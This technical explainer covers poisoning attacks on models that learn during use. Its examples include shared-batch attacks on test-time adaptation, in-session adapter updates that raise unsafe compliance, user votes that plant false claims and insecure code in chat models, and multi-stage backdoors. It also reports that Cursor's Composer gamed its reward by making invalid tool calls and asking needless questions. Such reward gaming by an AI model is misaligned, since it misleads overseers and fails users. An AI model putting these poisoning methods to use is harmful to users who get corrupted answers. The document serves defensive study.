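Google tests each keyboard model before release and does not change its parameters afterwards. Test-time adaptation updates a model on the unlabelled inputs it receives while in use, so the next user gets the updated model without such a test. Researchers have mostly studied it in image classifiers, which lose accuracy when new images differ from the training images, for example because of fog or a blurred lens.

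### How a classifier adapts without labels

A widely used method called TENT changes only the network's batch normalization layers. Such a layer rescales each feature, a number that the network computes from an image:

output = γ × (input − mean) / spread + β

An ordinary classifier learns γ and β in training, records the mean and standard deviation of each feature, and then keeps all four fixed. TENT recomputes the mean and standard deviation on each incoming batch, often of 200 images. If fog raises a feature by the same amount in every image, subtracting the new mean removes the effect. TENT then takes a gradient step on γ and β to lower the entropy of its predictions on the batch, which makes them more confident. Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of 100% and highest when all classes are equally likely. The new γ and β carry over to the next batch.

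*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the benefit of adaptation on CIFAR10-C, a version of the CIFAR10 images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. The classifier got 44% of the images wrong without adaptation and 20% wrong when it adapted using TENT.

A simpler method, DUA, leaves γ and β alone and updates only the mean and the variance, one image at a time:

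new mean = (1 − w) × old mean + w × mean for the current image

This is exponential forgetting with λ = 1 − w. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) let w fall from about 0.1 to 0.005, so the memory length grows from about 10 images to 200.

### Learning without an error signal

An echo canceller corrects its parameters by comparing its prediction with what the microphone picks up. TENT learns from its own predictions alone, because it isn't given labels for the images.

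The effect is easy to see with two classes. Let p be the probability of the first class and s = ln(p/(1−p)) its log-odds. The slope of the entropy with respect to s is −s·p·(1−p), so if s could move freely, a gradient step of size μ would change it by

μ·s·p·(1−p)

This change always has the same sign as s, so it strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers. If the classifier assigns a 60% probability of "dog" to a picture of a cat, the update raises that probability. Once p is close to 0 or 1, p·(1−p) is close to zero and the updates nearly stop. Honest images may therefore fail to pull a displaced parameter back, unlike the honest data in the leakage example, and if the model misclassifies many of them, they can push the parameter further away.

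Adaptation can fail without any attacker. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) studies "model collapse", in which errors build up until the classifier assigns every image to a few classes. The paper uses CCC, a benchmark of long streams of photographs from 1,000 classes, in which one corruption gradually replaces another. On the hardest level, a classifier without adaptation was right 1.3% of the time, while one adapted with ETA, a refinement of TENT, was right 0.3% of the time.

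Even CMF, a method inspired by the Kalman filter, fell to 0.9% on that level, although it did much better than the unadapted classifier on the easier ones. A Kalman filter corrects its estimate with measurements of the system, whereas CMF has only the model's own guesses. *RDumb* (2023) also reports that a model's weights grow over time when it keeps lowering the entropy of its predictions, much as the parameters of the early adaptive controllers drifted.

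### Attacks through a shared batch

Recomputing the statistics on each batch lets one user's images affect another's results immediately. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 in honest users' images, and an attacker adds 10 images with a value of 8 to a batch of 200. The batch mean becomes 0.4 and the spread 2.0. A value of 1 in an honest user's image should stay at 1 after rescaling, but it becomes (1 − 0.4)/2.0 = 0.3.

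Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, tested such attacks with batches of 200 images. Their attacker knows the model's current weights and can read the other users' images in the batch. An attacker who supplied 20% of the batch raised the error on honest users' CIFAR10-C images from 10.7% to 28.0%. On ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, supplying 10% raised it from 47.8% to 79.0%. These figures are for a classifier that only recomputes its statistics. TENT, which also updates weights, did only slightly better.

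An attacker who controlled 5% of an ImageNet-C batch could also target a single image they had not tampered with. They made the classifier give that image a randomly chosen wrong label in at least 92.8% of trials with each of six adaptation methods.

When a classifier recomputes its statistics from scratch for each batch, this damage ends with the batch. Damage lasts longer when it comes through updated weights or statistics that carry over to later batches.

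### Attacks with less knowledge

Cong and colleagues studied lasting damage by a weaker attacker, who sees neither the model's weights nor its outputs, but knows which adaptation method it uses and has images similar to its training data. The attacker can use these images to train a substitute model and design harmful images on it. The researchers attacked four adaptation methods: TENT, DUA, RPL and TTT. RPL is a variant of TENT that is less sensitive to wrong predictions. TTT adapts by training on a side task, recognising how far an image is rotated.

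Attacking DUA didn't require a substitute model. Ten images with random noise added cut a classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR100 images from 76.2% to 41.8%. Ten were enough because the forgetting rule gives the first ten images, which arrive while w is still high, a combined 55% of the weight in the statistics. Once w has settled at 0.005, ten images would get only about 5%.

The same rule explains how DUA recovers. Accuracy on blurred CIFAR10 images ended at 66.2% when 500 poisoned images came before 500 honest ones, and at 44.4% when the order was reversed. In both cases, the last 500 images had about 92% of the weight.

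Unpoisoned images that arrive before an attack give only partial protection. With TTT, which updates far more parameters than TENT, 5,000 unpoisoned images raised accuracy on blurred images by 8.5 percentage points, and 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6 points. When each batch sent to TENT had a 20% chance of being poisoned, accuracy fell by 2.9 points on clean images and 11.6 points on low-contrast ones.

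Su and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated the danger. A cloud service wouldn't normally reveal weights that change with every batch, or let one user see another's images, so they think the attacker Wu and colleagues assume knows more than a real one would. In their own tests, the attacker knows the original weights, which are often public, and sees the model's answers to images the attacker submitted. They also put poisoned images in separate batches between the honest ones, so the poisoned images can't distort the statistics of an honest batch and can do harm only through changes the model carries over from earlier batches.

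Hiding the live weights was a weak defence. The attacker trained a copy on the model's answers and used it to design the next images. Against TENT on CIFAR10-C, this raised the error on honest images to 73.9%, compared with 73.6% for the same attack using the live weights. An attacker who used only the original weights raised it to at most 63.0%.

The table shows the error on unpoisoned images under the most damaging attack tested, with poisoned batches spread evenly through the stream. SAR skips images for which the model's predictions are uncertain. CoTTA learns from a moving average of its own weights and randomly resets some weights to their original values. ROID continually mixes the original weights back in.

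| Method | CIFAR10-C, no attack | CIFAR10-C, attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 43.8% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| TENT | 19.7% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 61.3% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 53.4% | 59.9% |

This attacker knows less than the one in the study by Wu and colleagues but supplies far more of the data (ν = 50%). CoTTA and ROID still lost only two to six points. On ImageNet-C, every adapted classifier did better under attack than one that never adapted. But on CIFAR10-C, TENT did much worse than no adaptation, so the claim that earlier work overstated the risk depends heavily on the adaptation method.

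*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that makes the classifier misread only images carrying a chosen trigger. Its other predictions look normal, so an operator who tracked overall accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

### Medians and skipped samples

In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replace the batch mean in the normalization layers with the median. They prove that a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount, whereas the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as less than half of the values are malicious. If the honest values follow a bell curve, an attacker who controls 20% of the values can move the median by at most about 0.32 standard deviations. The median works like clipping in an adaptive filter, because it limits the influence of each value however large that value is.

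The theorem covers only the centre of the data, not the spread, which MedBN still calculates as an average of squared distances. In the example with ten malicious values of 8, the median moves by less than 0.07, but the spread still doubles, and an honest value of 1 becomes 0.46. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the spread, which defended well but reduced accuracy too much.

For a classifier that only recomputes its statistics, MedBN lowered the error under attack from 31.0% to 22.3% on CIFAR10-C (ν = 20%) and from 81.5% to 69.7% on ImageNet-C (ν = 10%). Without an attack, it raised the error from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR10-C and from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C. The median therefore removed almost all of the attack's effect on ImageNet-C.

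Another defence skips images on which the model is unsure. This is closer to the controller rule that skips implausibly large errors than to a dead zone, which does nearly the reverse by ignoring small errors. But the controller rule compares a prediction with a measurement, while this defence relies only on the model's confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong.

Su and colleagues tested the rule on a classifier that lowers its entropy as TENT does. They set a strict threshold, so with ten classes the model learned only from images it classified with at least roughly 98% confidence. When the attack used images that left the model unsure, the rule cut the error from 73.9% to 35.9%. When the attack used images that the model confidently got wrong, the rule cut the error only from 54.1% to 46.2%, which is still worse than no adaptation. Park and colleagues likewise found that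 when 20% of a batch was malicious, at least 15% of the images that passed such filters were malicious.

Two further measures in the tests by Su and colleagues brought the error down to about 20% under both attacks, almost the level without an attack. One trained the model to give the same answer for altered copies of an image, which has no close counterpart in filters. The other trained it on predictions from a moving average of its weights, with a memory of 1,000 updates. As in a filter, a long memory slows a steady push without stopping it, so an attack several times longer than the memory would be a harder test.

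### Going back to the original weights

CoTTA's random restoration acts like leakage. After each update, every weight has a small chance of returning to its original value. If that chance is 1%, restoration shrinks the expected displacement by 1% per update, as leakage does at a rate of a = 0.01. Leakage is most useful in directions where honest data don't pull the weights toward any value, and without labels there may be many such directions.

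In tests by Su and colleagues, random restoration alone lowered the error from 54.1% to 29.7% under the confident attack and from 73.9% to 50.7% under the other. It added nothing once the other measures were in place. It also removes useful adaptation along with harmful adaptation, which may be one reason CoTTA did poorly on long streams. Lim and colleagues found that CoTTA was right 17.5% of the time on the easiest level of CCC, compared with 33.9% for a classifier that never adapts.

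Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to the normalization statistics, mixing 60% of the training values with 40% of the batch values. An attacker can then shift the mean only 40% as far, but the classifier also follows only 40% of a real change. On ImageNet-C, accuracy began to fall only when the training values made up more than 60% of the mixture. Using the mixture with a base model trained to resist manipulated images cut the success rate of single-victim attacks to about 20% when the attacker supplied 10% of the batch. Wu and colleagues warn that attackers with more images may still succeed.

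*RDumb* introduced the periodic reset, which returns all the weights to their original values at fixed intervals, for example every 1,000 steps. This limits the displacement to what an attacker can achieve between two resets. With the push of 0.001 per step from the leakage example, that is 1.0 after 1,000 steps, whereas leakage with a = 0.01 would hold it at 0.1. A covariance reset in a filter is different because it keeps the estimate and gives the next data more influence.

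According to *RDumb*, resets do little harm because the model adapts quickly from scratch. But *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports sharp drops in accuracy right after each reset and questions whether one interval suits every case. Lim and colleagues instead reset only part of the network, and only when the model seems close to collapse. They measure how strongly the predictions for a batch concentrate on a few classes and compare this concentration with its moving average. If it is above the average, they restore the layers nearest the output, where they expect the damage to begin, and they restore more layers the further it exceeds the average.

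The table gives their accuracies on the three levels of CCC.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA with periodic full resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with adaptive partial resets | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with periodic full resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with adaptive partial resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

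Periodic resets keep ETA from collapsing, since it has no other protection. They help ROID only on the hardest level, probably because ROID already pulls its weights back towards their original values. The adaptive version also pulls important weights towards values from earlier in the stream, so its results are not due to the resets alone. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) obtained a similar gain by resetting when a detector signals drift. On the medium level, this was two to three points more accurate than resetting at fixed intervals.

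The CCC benchmark contains no attackers, who could manipulate an adaptive trigger. They could send many images of one class to cause unnecessary resets. That might do little harm, since Lim and colleagues found that a lower threshold improved accuracy despite causing more false alarms. Attacks that avoid triggering a reset are probably more dangerous. The moving average rises as predictions become more concentrated, so a slow attack could raise it gradually, as in the boiling-frog attacks. One of the attacks by Su and colleagues spreads its wrong answers evenly over the classes, which might not look like collapse. A fixed schedule is cruder, but an attacker can't delay its resets.

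### Chat models that update within a session

Some chat models can also learn while in use. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that update an adapter, a small set of added parameters, on each message from the user. The service discards the adapter when the conversation ends. The researchers sent the same messages to four open-weight models with the updates switched on and off. Switching updates on raised the rate at which the models complied with unsafe requests by an average of 13 percentage points. Most of the increase disappeared when the models received the same messages but learned from other text.

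Within a session, the user supplies all the data, so ν is 100%. Rules that rely on an honest majority, such as taking a median, can't help. Feng and colleagues found that a separate model that screened each message flagged every attack before the final request. A detector that looked for signs of harm in the updated parameters missed every successful attack on the model they tested.

Discarding the adapter at the end of every session fully resets the model, so the displacement can't build up across sessions and other users never receive the altered parameters. In this experiment, the altered parameters would also have had less effect in other sessions. Without the earlier conversation, one adapted model complied with 8% of the unsafe requests from its own sessions and 2.1% of those from other sessions, compared with 1% before adaptation.

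But the reset comes after the model has answered, so it can't take back harmful instructions the user has already copied or an email the model has sent through a connected tool. An attacker can also start a new session and repeat the attack. The attacker may also be someone other than the user. If a user pastes a document into the chat, its text becomes training data too, and its author could influence the answers the user gets for the rest of the session.

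Resetting the adapter also does not erase what the service stores elsewhere, which may include transcripts and notes about the user for later conversations. If the operator trains the next version of the model on those transcripts, an attacker's messages can still affect the parameters used for every user.

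## Language models trained on votes from their users

Many chat services let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Some operators train the next version of the model on these votes, so each time step is a whole release. A user chooses the prompt and the vote, but the model writes the answer.

### How a vote changes the model

Preference tuning compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen reference model, π_ref, usually the version from which the training starts. For an answer y to a prompt x, the comparison is

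r(x, y) = ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

This log-ratio is 0 at the start and rises as the answer becomes likelier than it was. *KTO* (2024) introduced a method that learns from single votes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, write its loss for one vote as

loss = 1 − σ(f·β·[r(x, y) − z])

Here f is +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). z is the average log-ratio of the model's own answers, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference. β sets how quickly a vote's effect fades. Lowering the loss makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

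Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers instead, with the loss −ln σ(β·[r(preferred) − r(rejected)]). A third method trains a reward model on the preferences, then uses reinforcement learning, often the PPO algorithm, to raise the predicted reward while penalising distance from the reference model.

A single vote carries less information than a comparison, but votes are plentiful and easy to collect, and *KTO* was based on the idea that their volume would make up for this. According to Hillel and colleagues, developers had several reasons to think user votes were safe. They expected votes from many users to dilute those of any one malicious user, and they expected preference tuning to affect tone and style rather than factual knowledge. Users also can't write the model's answers themselves.

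Votes can mislead a model even without an attacker. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, found that people often approve the last message of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Its developers therefore used predicted votes only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

### Planting a claim

Hillel and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, tested an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The attacker writes prompts that make the model sometimes give a false answer and otherwise a true one, then approves the false answers. The model must give the false answer sometimes but not always, because the attacker can't vote for an answer that never appears or make one more likely if it always appears. Such prompts produced the false answer 43% of the time with GPT-5, 47% with Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% with Zephyr-7B.

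In the main experiment, Zephyr learned from 2,000 examples using KTO. Of these, 200 supported the claim that an invented animal exists, and the other 1,800 came from a public preference dataset that stood in for ordinary users. At the rate Zephyr gave false answers, an attacker would need about 300 requests to obtain 200 of them.

When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% of the time after it. The rate after the attack was 65% when the attack prompts also contained the question that the attacker wanted to corrupt. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so an operator who checked only such scores would not have noticed the attack.

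Random choice between two options gives 50%, so the 51% means that the attack erased a correct preference, but not that it planted a false one. The 65% is better evidence of a planted claim.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and false financial news. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, 16% of its answers contained the poison. The ICLR 2026 workshop poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives 11% for the animal and 8% for the news.

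Insecure code was easier to plant. After 200 votes for code that skips a security check on network connections, the model skipped the check in 60% of its own solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to overturn what it has learned.

They also repeated the animal experiment with DPO and call the effect comparable, but the figures are far lower: about 11% in the two-choice test and 5% in open answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap when 10% of the training pairs were poisoned. The models preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to their answers to new prompts.

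DPO is not safe in general, though. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on models that read images as well as text, using the training pairs expected to shift the model's preferences most. Poisoning 2% of the pairs made two Qwen models give misleading answers about the healthiness of junk food in 87% and 97% of trials, and InternVL3.5-8B in 48.5%. An attacker who can choose the training pairs has much more control than one who can only vote.

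### The dilution test

A 10% share is unrealistic for one user of a large service, so the effect of adding more ordinary votes matters more than the headline result. Hillel and colleagues tested this with the false financial news. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the success rate in the two-choice test was 85% beside 2,000 ordinary examples and 73% beside 10,000. Without any poison it was 34%. (The newest version of the paper prints a ratio of 1:100 for the 73% result, which would mean only 100 poisoned examples, but an earlier version implies 1:10.)

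The table compares these results with a running mean. The third row is for an attacker who always adds an offset of 1, and the fourth uses the intrusion detector's ceiling of ν/(1−ν).

| | 2,000 ordinary examples | 10,000 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples per ordinary one | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Attacker's share ν | 33% | 9% |
| Displacement of a mean, fixed offset | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Displacement of a mean, re-aimed attack | 0.50 | 0.10 |
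| Success rate of the vote attack | 85% | 73% |
| Rise in log-odds from the 34% baseline | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The re-aimed attack on a mean loses four-fifths of its displacement, while the success rate of the vote attack falls by only 12 percentage points. These falls are not directly comparable, because displacement can shrink without changing the success rate. For example, a model that picked the false statement whenever its displacement exceeded 0.05 would still pick it after the displacement fell from 0.50 to 0.10.

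Log-odds give a fairer comparison because they don't level off near 100%. By that measure, the attack lost about 30% of its effect, which is still far less than the mean lost. The conversion is rough because it treats all the test questions as equally easy to corrupt.

### Why unrelated votes give little protection

Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is "largely orthogonal" to it. In a running mean, every honest sample pulls back the number the attacker is pushing, but a vote on a recipe contains almost no information about an invented animal or a stock-market crash that never happened. In adaptive-control terms, ordinary votes don't excite the poisoned examples' direction, so they do little to correct the planted claim. This explanation is an inference from the results, and the experiments varied only the amount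 of ordinary feedback, not its subject.

A simple model makes the inference more precise. Let each poisoned example add p to the displacement, and let each ordinary example remove a fraction g of it. If the examples arrive in random order, the displacement after one pass through the data is about

D = p·N_p × [1 − e^(−g·N_c)] / (g·N_c)

where N_p is the number of poisoned examples and N_c the number of ordinary ones. When g·N_c is small, D is close to p·N_p, and only the number of poisoned examples matters. When g·N_c is large, D approaches (p/g)·(N_p/N_c), and dilution works as it does for the mean.

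Fitting the formula to the two log-odds figures gives g ≈ 0.0001, so an ordinary example would remove about 0.01% of the displacement. With 100,000 ordinary examples, the formula predicts a success rate of about 40%, close to the baseline of 34%. Dilution might therefore still protect a service that collects very many votes. This is only an illustration, because two results can't test a formula with two adjustable constants.

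The drop may also have been small because 1,000 poisoned examples were more than the attack needed. Hillel and colleagues report a statistically significant effect with only 100. A better test would keep the number of honest votes fixed and vary how many of them concern the planted subject. If the drop was small because too few honest votes concerned that subject, a few dozen votes on it should weaken the attack more than thousands on other subjects.

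Research on other kinds of training suggests the same. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a 2026 study of false claims planted in public discussions, found that its smallest model (65 million parameters) favoured the attacker's choice 18.6 percentage points more often when 0.1% of its training text was poisoned. When only 0.001% was poisoned, a hundredth as much, the difference was still 3.0 points, about a sixth as large.

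Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, whatever the size of the dataset. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. Unpoisoned text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it may do little to counteract the hidden behaviour.

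By contrast, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who wants to control all of the model's behaviour. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) summarises the result as showing that the number of poisoned pairs the attacker needs grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. This attacker has to overcome honest data on every subject, so more honest data make the attack harder.

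### What the reference model limits

In the version with a reward model, the reference model limits how much a given reward can change an answer's probability. The best solution to the training problem is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·e^(reward/β)

Suppose poisoned votes raise the reward of a false answer by 1 relative to the true one, and β = 0.1. The odds of the false answer then rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Its probability rises to only about 2% if the reference model gave it once in a million times, but to 99.9% if the reference model gave it 5% of the time. The reference model therefore protects mainly against answers that it almost never gave, which may partly explain why the insecure code was easier to plant.

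The DPO and KTO losses have no separate term that pulls the model back toward the reference model. When all the votes on a subject favour the same answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as that answer becomes more likely, so no finite log-ratio minimises it. The gradient shrinks as the log-ratio grows but never changes sign, and in practice the model keeps moving until training ends.

KTO's push fades in a similar way. At β = 0.1, the setting in the MIT and IBM experiments, and with z held at 0, an approved answer that is 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model still receives 79% of the strongest push. The loss also limits the slope any one vote can contribute, somewhat like clipping, but thousands of votes in the same direction can still add up.

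An operator could monitor the average distance from the reference over all prompts, but would miss a change on a rare subject. If the probability of one false answer rises from 5% to 65%, the distance on that prompt is about 1.3. If only one prompt in 100,000 concerns the subject, the change adds 0.000013 to the average.

### How many false votes an attack needs

Yang and colleagues add an explicit penalty, (λ/2)·|θ − θ_ref|², to the DPO loss, which acts as leakage towards the reference parameters. Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not a forgetting factor. They study a simplified model in which the log-odds between two answers are a weighted sum of known features. In this model, reversing one preference label changes the gradient of the loss by a vector that does not depend on the parameters and has length at most 2β.

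To make training end at a chosen target, the attacker has to cancel the slope of the honest loss there. This takes at least G/(2β) reversed labels, where G is the length of the slope and measures how strongly the honest votes and the reference together pull the parameters back from the target.

The same reasoning applies to an attacker who adds votes. In a single direction with β = 0.1 and λ = 1, an attacker might want to raise the log-odds of a false answer by 2, for example from 50% to 88%. At that target, each added comparison with a feature difference of 1 pushes with a strength of 0.045, and the reference pulls back with a strength of 2. The attacker therefore needs 45 comparisons, however many votes the dataset contains on other subjects. If 1,000 honest comparisons on the same subject support the original odds, the attacker needs about 155, and if 100,000 do, about 11,000.

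This calculation assumes that the operator sums the losses over all votes. If the operator averages them and keeps λ fixed, the reference pull grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and votes on unrelated subjects do make the attack harder. But the stronger pull also holds back honest changes on rare subjects, as leakage always does.

Yang and colleagues also give certificates, conditions under which no choice of K reversed labels can reach the target exactly. One condition is that G exceeds √K times the spectral norm of the matrix of all possible changes. This norm measures how much the changes can reinforce one another. Changes at right angles combine in proportion to √K and aligned changes in proportion to K, as random and coordinated disturbances do.

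In a test on 50 real comparisons with a planted attack of seven reversed labels, both search methods recovered the attack exactly. That attacker sees the whole dataset and can change other people's labels. An ordinary user can do neither, but can submit new votes on a subject where G is small.

### Poison in several training stages

Preference tuning usually follows supervised fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both stages so that a trigger phrase would make the model comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) in supervised fine-tuning made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Preference tuning on clean data then lowered the success rate to almost zero.

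The honest preference data suppressed the planted behaviour even though they didn't contain its trigger. A network generalises, so honest data can change its behaviour on inputs they don't include. This is evidence against the strongest form of the explanation above, that nothing opposes a planted behaviour on an unusual subject.

But the backdoor wasn't entirely gone. The table gives success rates for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, after DPO.

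| Refusal examples poisoned | DPO pairs poisoned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed total percentage of poisoned data between the stages works better than putting it all in one. The percentages refer to different datasets, however, so equal totals don't mean equal numbers of examples. The result with a reward model and PPO is clearer. Poisoning either 5% of the reward model's comparisons or 2% of the refusal examples alone had almost no effect, but doing both succeeded on the larger models. An operator who tested each dataset separately would have judged both harmless.

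Later training can also weaken poison from pretraining without removing it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that after supervised fine-tuning, about 40% of the poison's effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

In these pipelines, each stage uses the previous stage's model as its reference. If that model is already poisoned, the reference term holds the new model near the poisoned version. Moving the reference at every release can also let the displacement build up, as with leakage. Suppose poisoned votes raise the reward of a false answer by 0.1 in every release, with β = 0.1. Each release can then multiply the answer's odds under its reference model by e. With the original model as a fixed reference, a probability of 5% rises to 12.5% and stays there. If the operator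 makes each release the reference for the next, the probability reaches 51% after three releases and 89% after five.

### Regret bounds for corrupted votes

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, prove a bound for an attacker who sees each honest preference label and can reverse up to C of them over K interactions. Apart from smaller terms and logarithms, the regret is at most of order

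(d/κ)·√(K/α) + d·C/(κ·α)

The reward depends on d known features, and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences in reward into preferences. The learner tries to maximise its average result in the worst fraction α of cases, which is the ordinary average when α = 1. At α = 0.05, each reversed label does 20 times as much damage as at α = 1, because an attacker can concentrate the damage on the worst cases.

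Their algorithm gives a label less weight when earlier data contain little information about its direction. Recursive least squares with forgetting gives such a label more weight, because its gain is highest in those directions. Capping the influence of votes on unfamiliar subjects makes it harder to plant a claim on a rare subject, but it also slows the model's learning from honest users who raise new subjects. The algorithm needs an upper limit on C, and if C is a fixed share of all the votes, the bound on average regret never falls to zero.

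Pooling preferences from more sources reduces noise, but not a bias that the sources share. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider M sources that all judge the same pairs. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from the correct ones by a total of ω over K interactions. Their algorithm has a regret of order √(K/M) + ω, which they prove is the best possible in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms. In one example, a learner that averages the labels and ignores the bias has a regret of at least order ω·√K, up to the maximum of K.

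Ignoring constants, these expressions give 60 for the careful algorithm and 5,000 for simple averaging when K = 10,000, M = 100 and ω = 50. The theorem allows every source to be biased, so it is pessimistic for the case where a single attacker votes on the same answers as 99 honest users. But users of a chat service rarely vote on the same answers. On a subject that only the attacker raises, M is effectively 1, however many people use the service.

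Low regret also doesn't rule out a planted falsehood. Suppose a model answers K = 1,000,000 questions, 10 of them about the planted subject, and each wrong answer adds 1 to its regret. Getting all 10 wrong adds only 10 to the total, while the regret from ordinary learning is of order √K, or about 1,000.

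## Production models updated from user feedback, and the checks before each release

The experiments with planted votes trained a model once, on a fixed dataset. In a product, the operator repeats the training, and each version of the model helps produce the data for the next. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has done this several times a day. It tests each version before release, so harmful feedback that gets into the training data affects users only if the model trained on it passes the tests.

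### Cursor's update loop

Cursor first ran such a loop for Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes the method, a form of reinforcement learning. The model chooses with some randomness, and training makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely.

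In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75·p − 0.25·(1−p) = p − 0.25

so training favours suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time. The calculation needs reactions to the current model, because the previous version made different choices. Cursor therefore released each new version quickly, and a full cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and the rate at which users accepted them was 28% higher.

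In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a much larger model that carries out whole coding tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, each cycle takes about five hours and starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software in the editor records how users react, and Cursor converts the reactions into rewards. It then updates all the model's weights and tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant loss, Cursor releases the new version to users.

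Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

In a later account, Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says Cursor was still updating the model from live use every few hours. Each update was a very large step because user reactions are noisy. In simulated training, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, which shows whether a poor result came from the task or from the attempt. A real user reacts to only one attempt, which makes learning less efficient and probably also makes a dishonest reaction harder to recognise.

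### Two behaviours that the rewards encouraged

Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a call was invalid. The model could therefore avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail, and it began to do so. The discarded examples would have corrected this behaviour, so Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

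The second behaviour was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. The model started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward would eventually have favoured editing again. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

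This resembles the adaptive controllers whose parameters drifted because nothing pulled them back. No user had to be hostile for it to happen.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such shortcuts are easier to catch in live training than in simulated training, because real users notice when the model fails to help them. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. In the editing problem, the reward probably did not capture what users wanted, because it favoured needless questions that presumably annoyed them.

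### What a hostile user could do

Jackson and colleagues do not discuss users who might deliberately cause Composer to drift. Cursor's announcements of two later models, *Introducing Composer 2.5* and *Introducing Grok 4.5*, don't describe the live loop or any defences for it.

The simplified Tab reward gives a rough idea of the danger. Suppose honest users accept a kind of suggestion 20% of the time, so training discourages it. Hostile accounts that always accept it can raise the overall rate above the 25% threshold if they supply more than 6.25% of the reactions to it. To suppress a suggestion that honest users accept 30% of the time, hostile accounts would have to reject it every time and supply more than 16.7% of the reactions.

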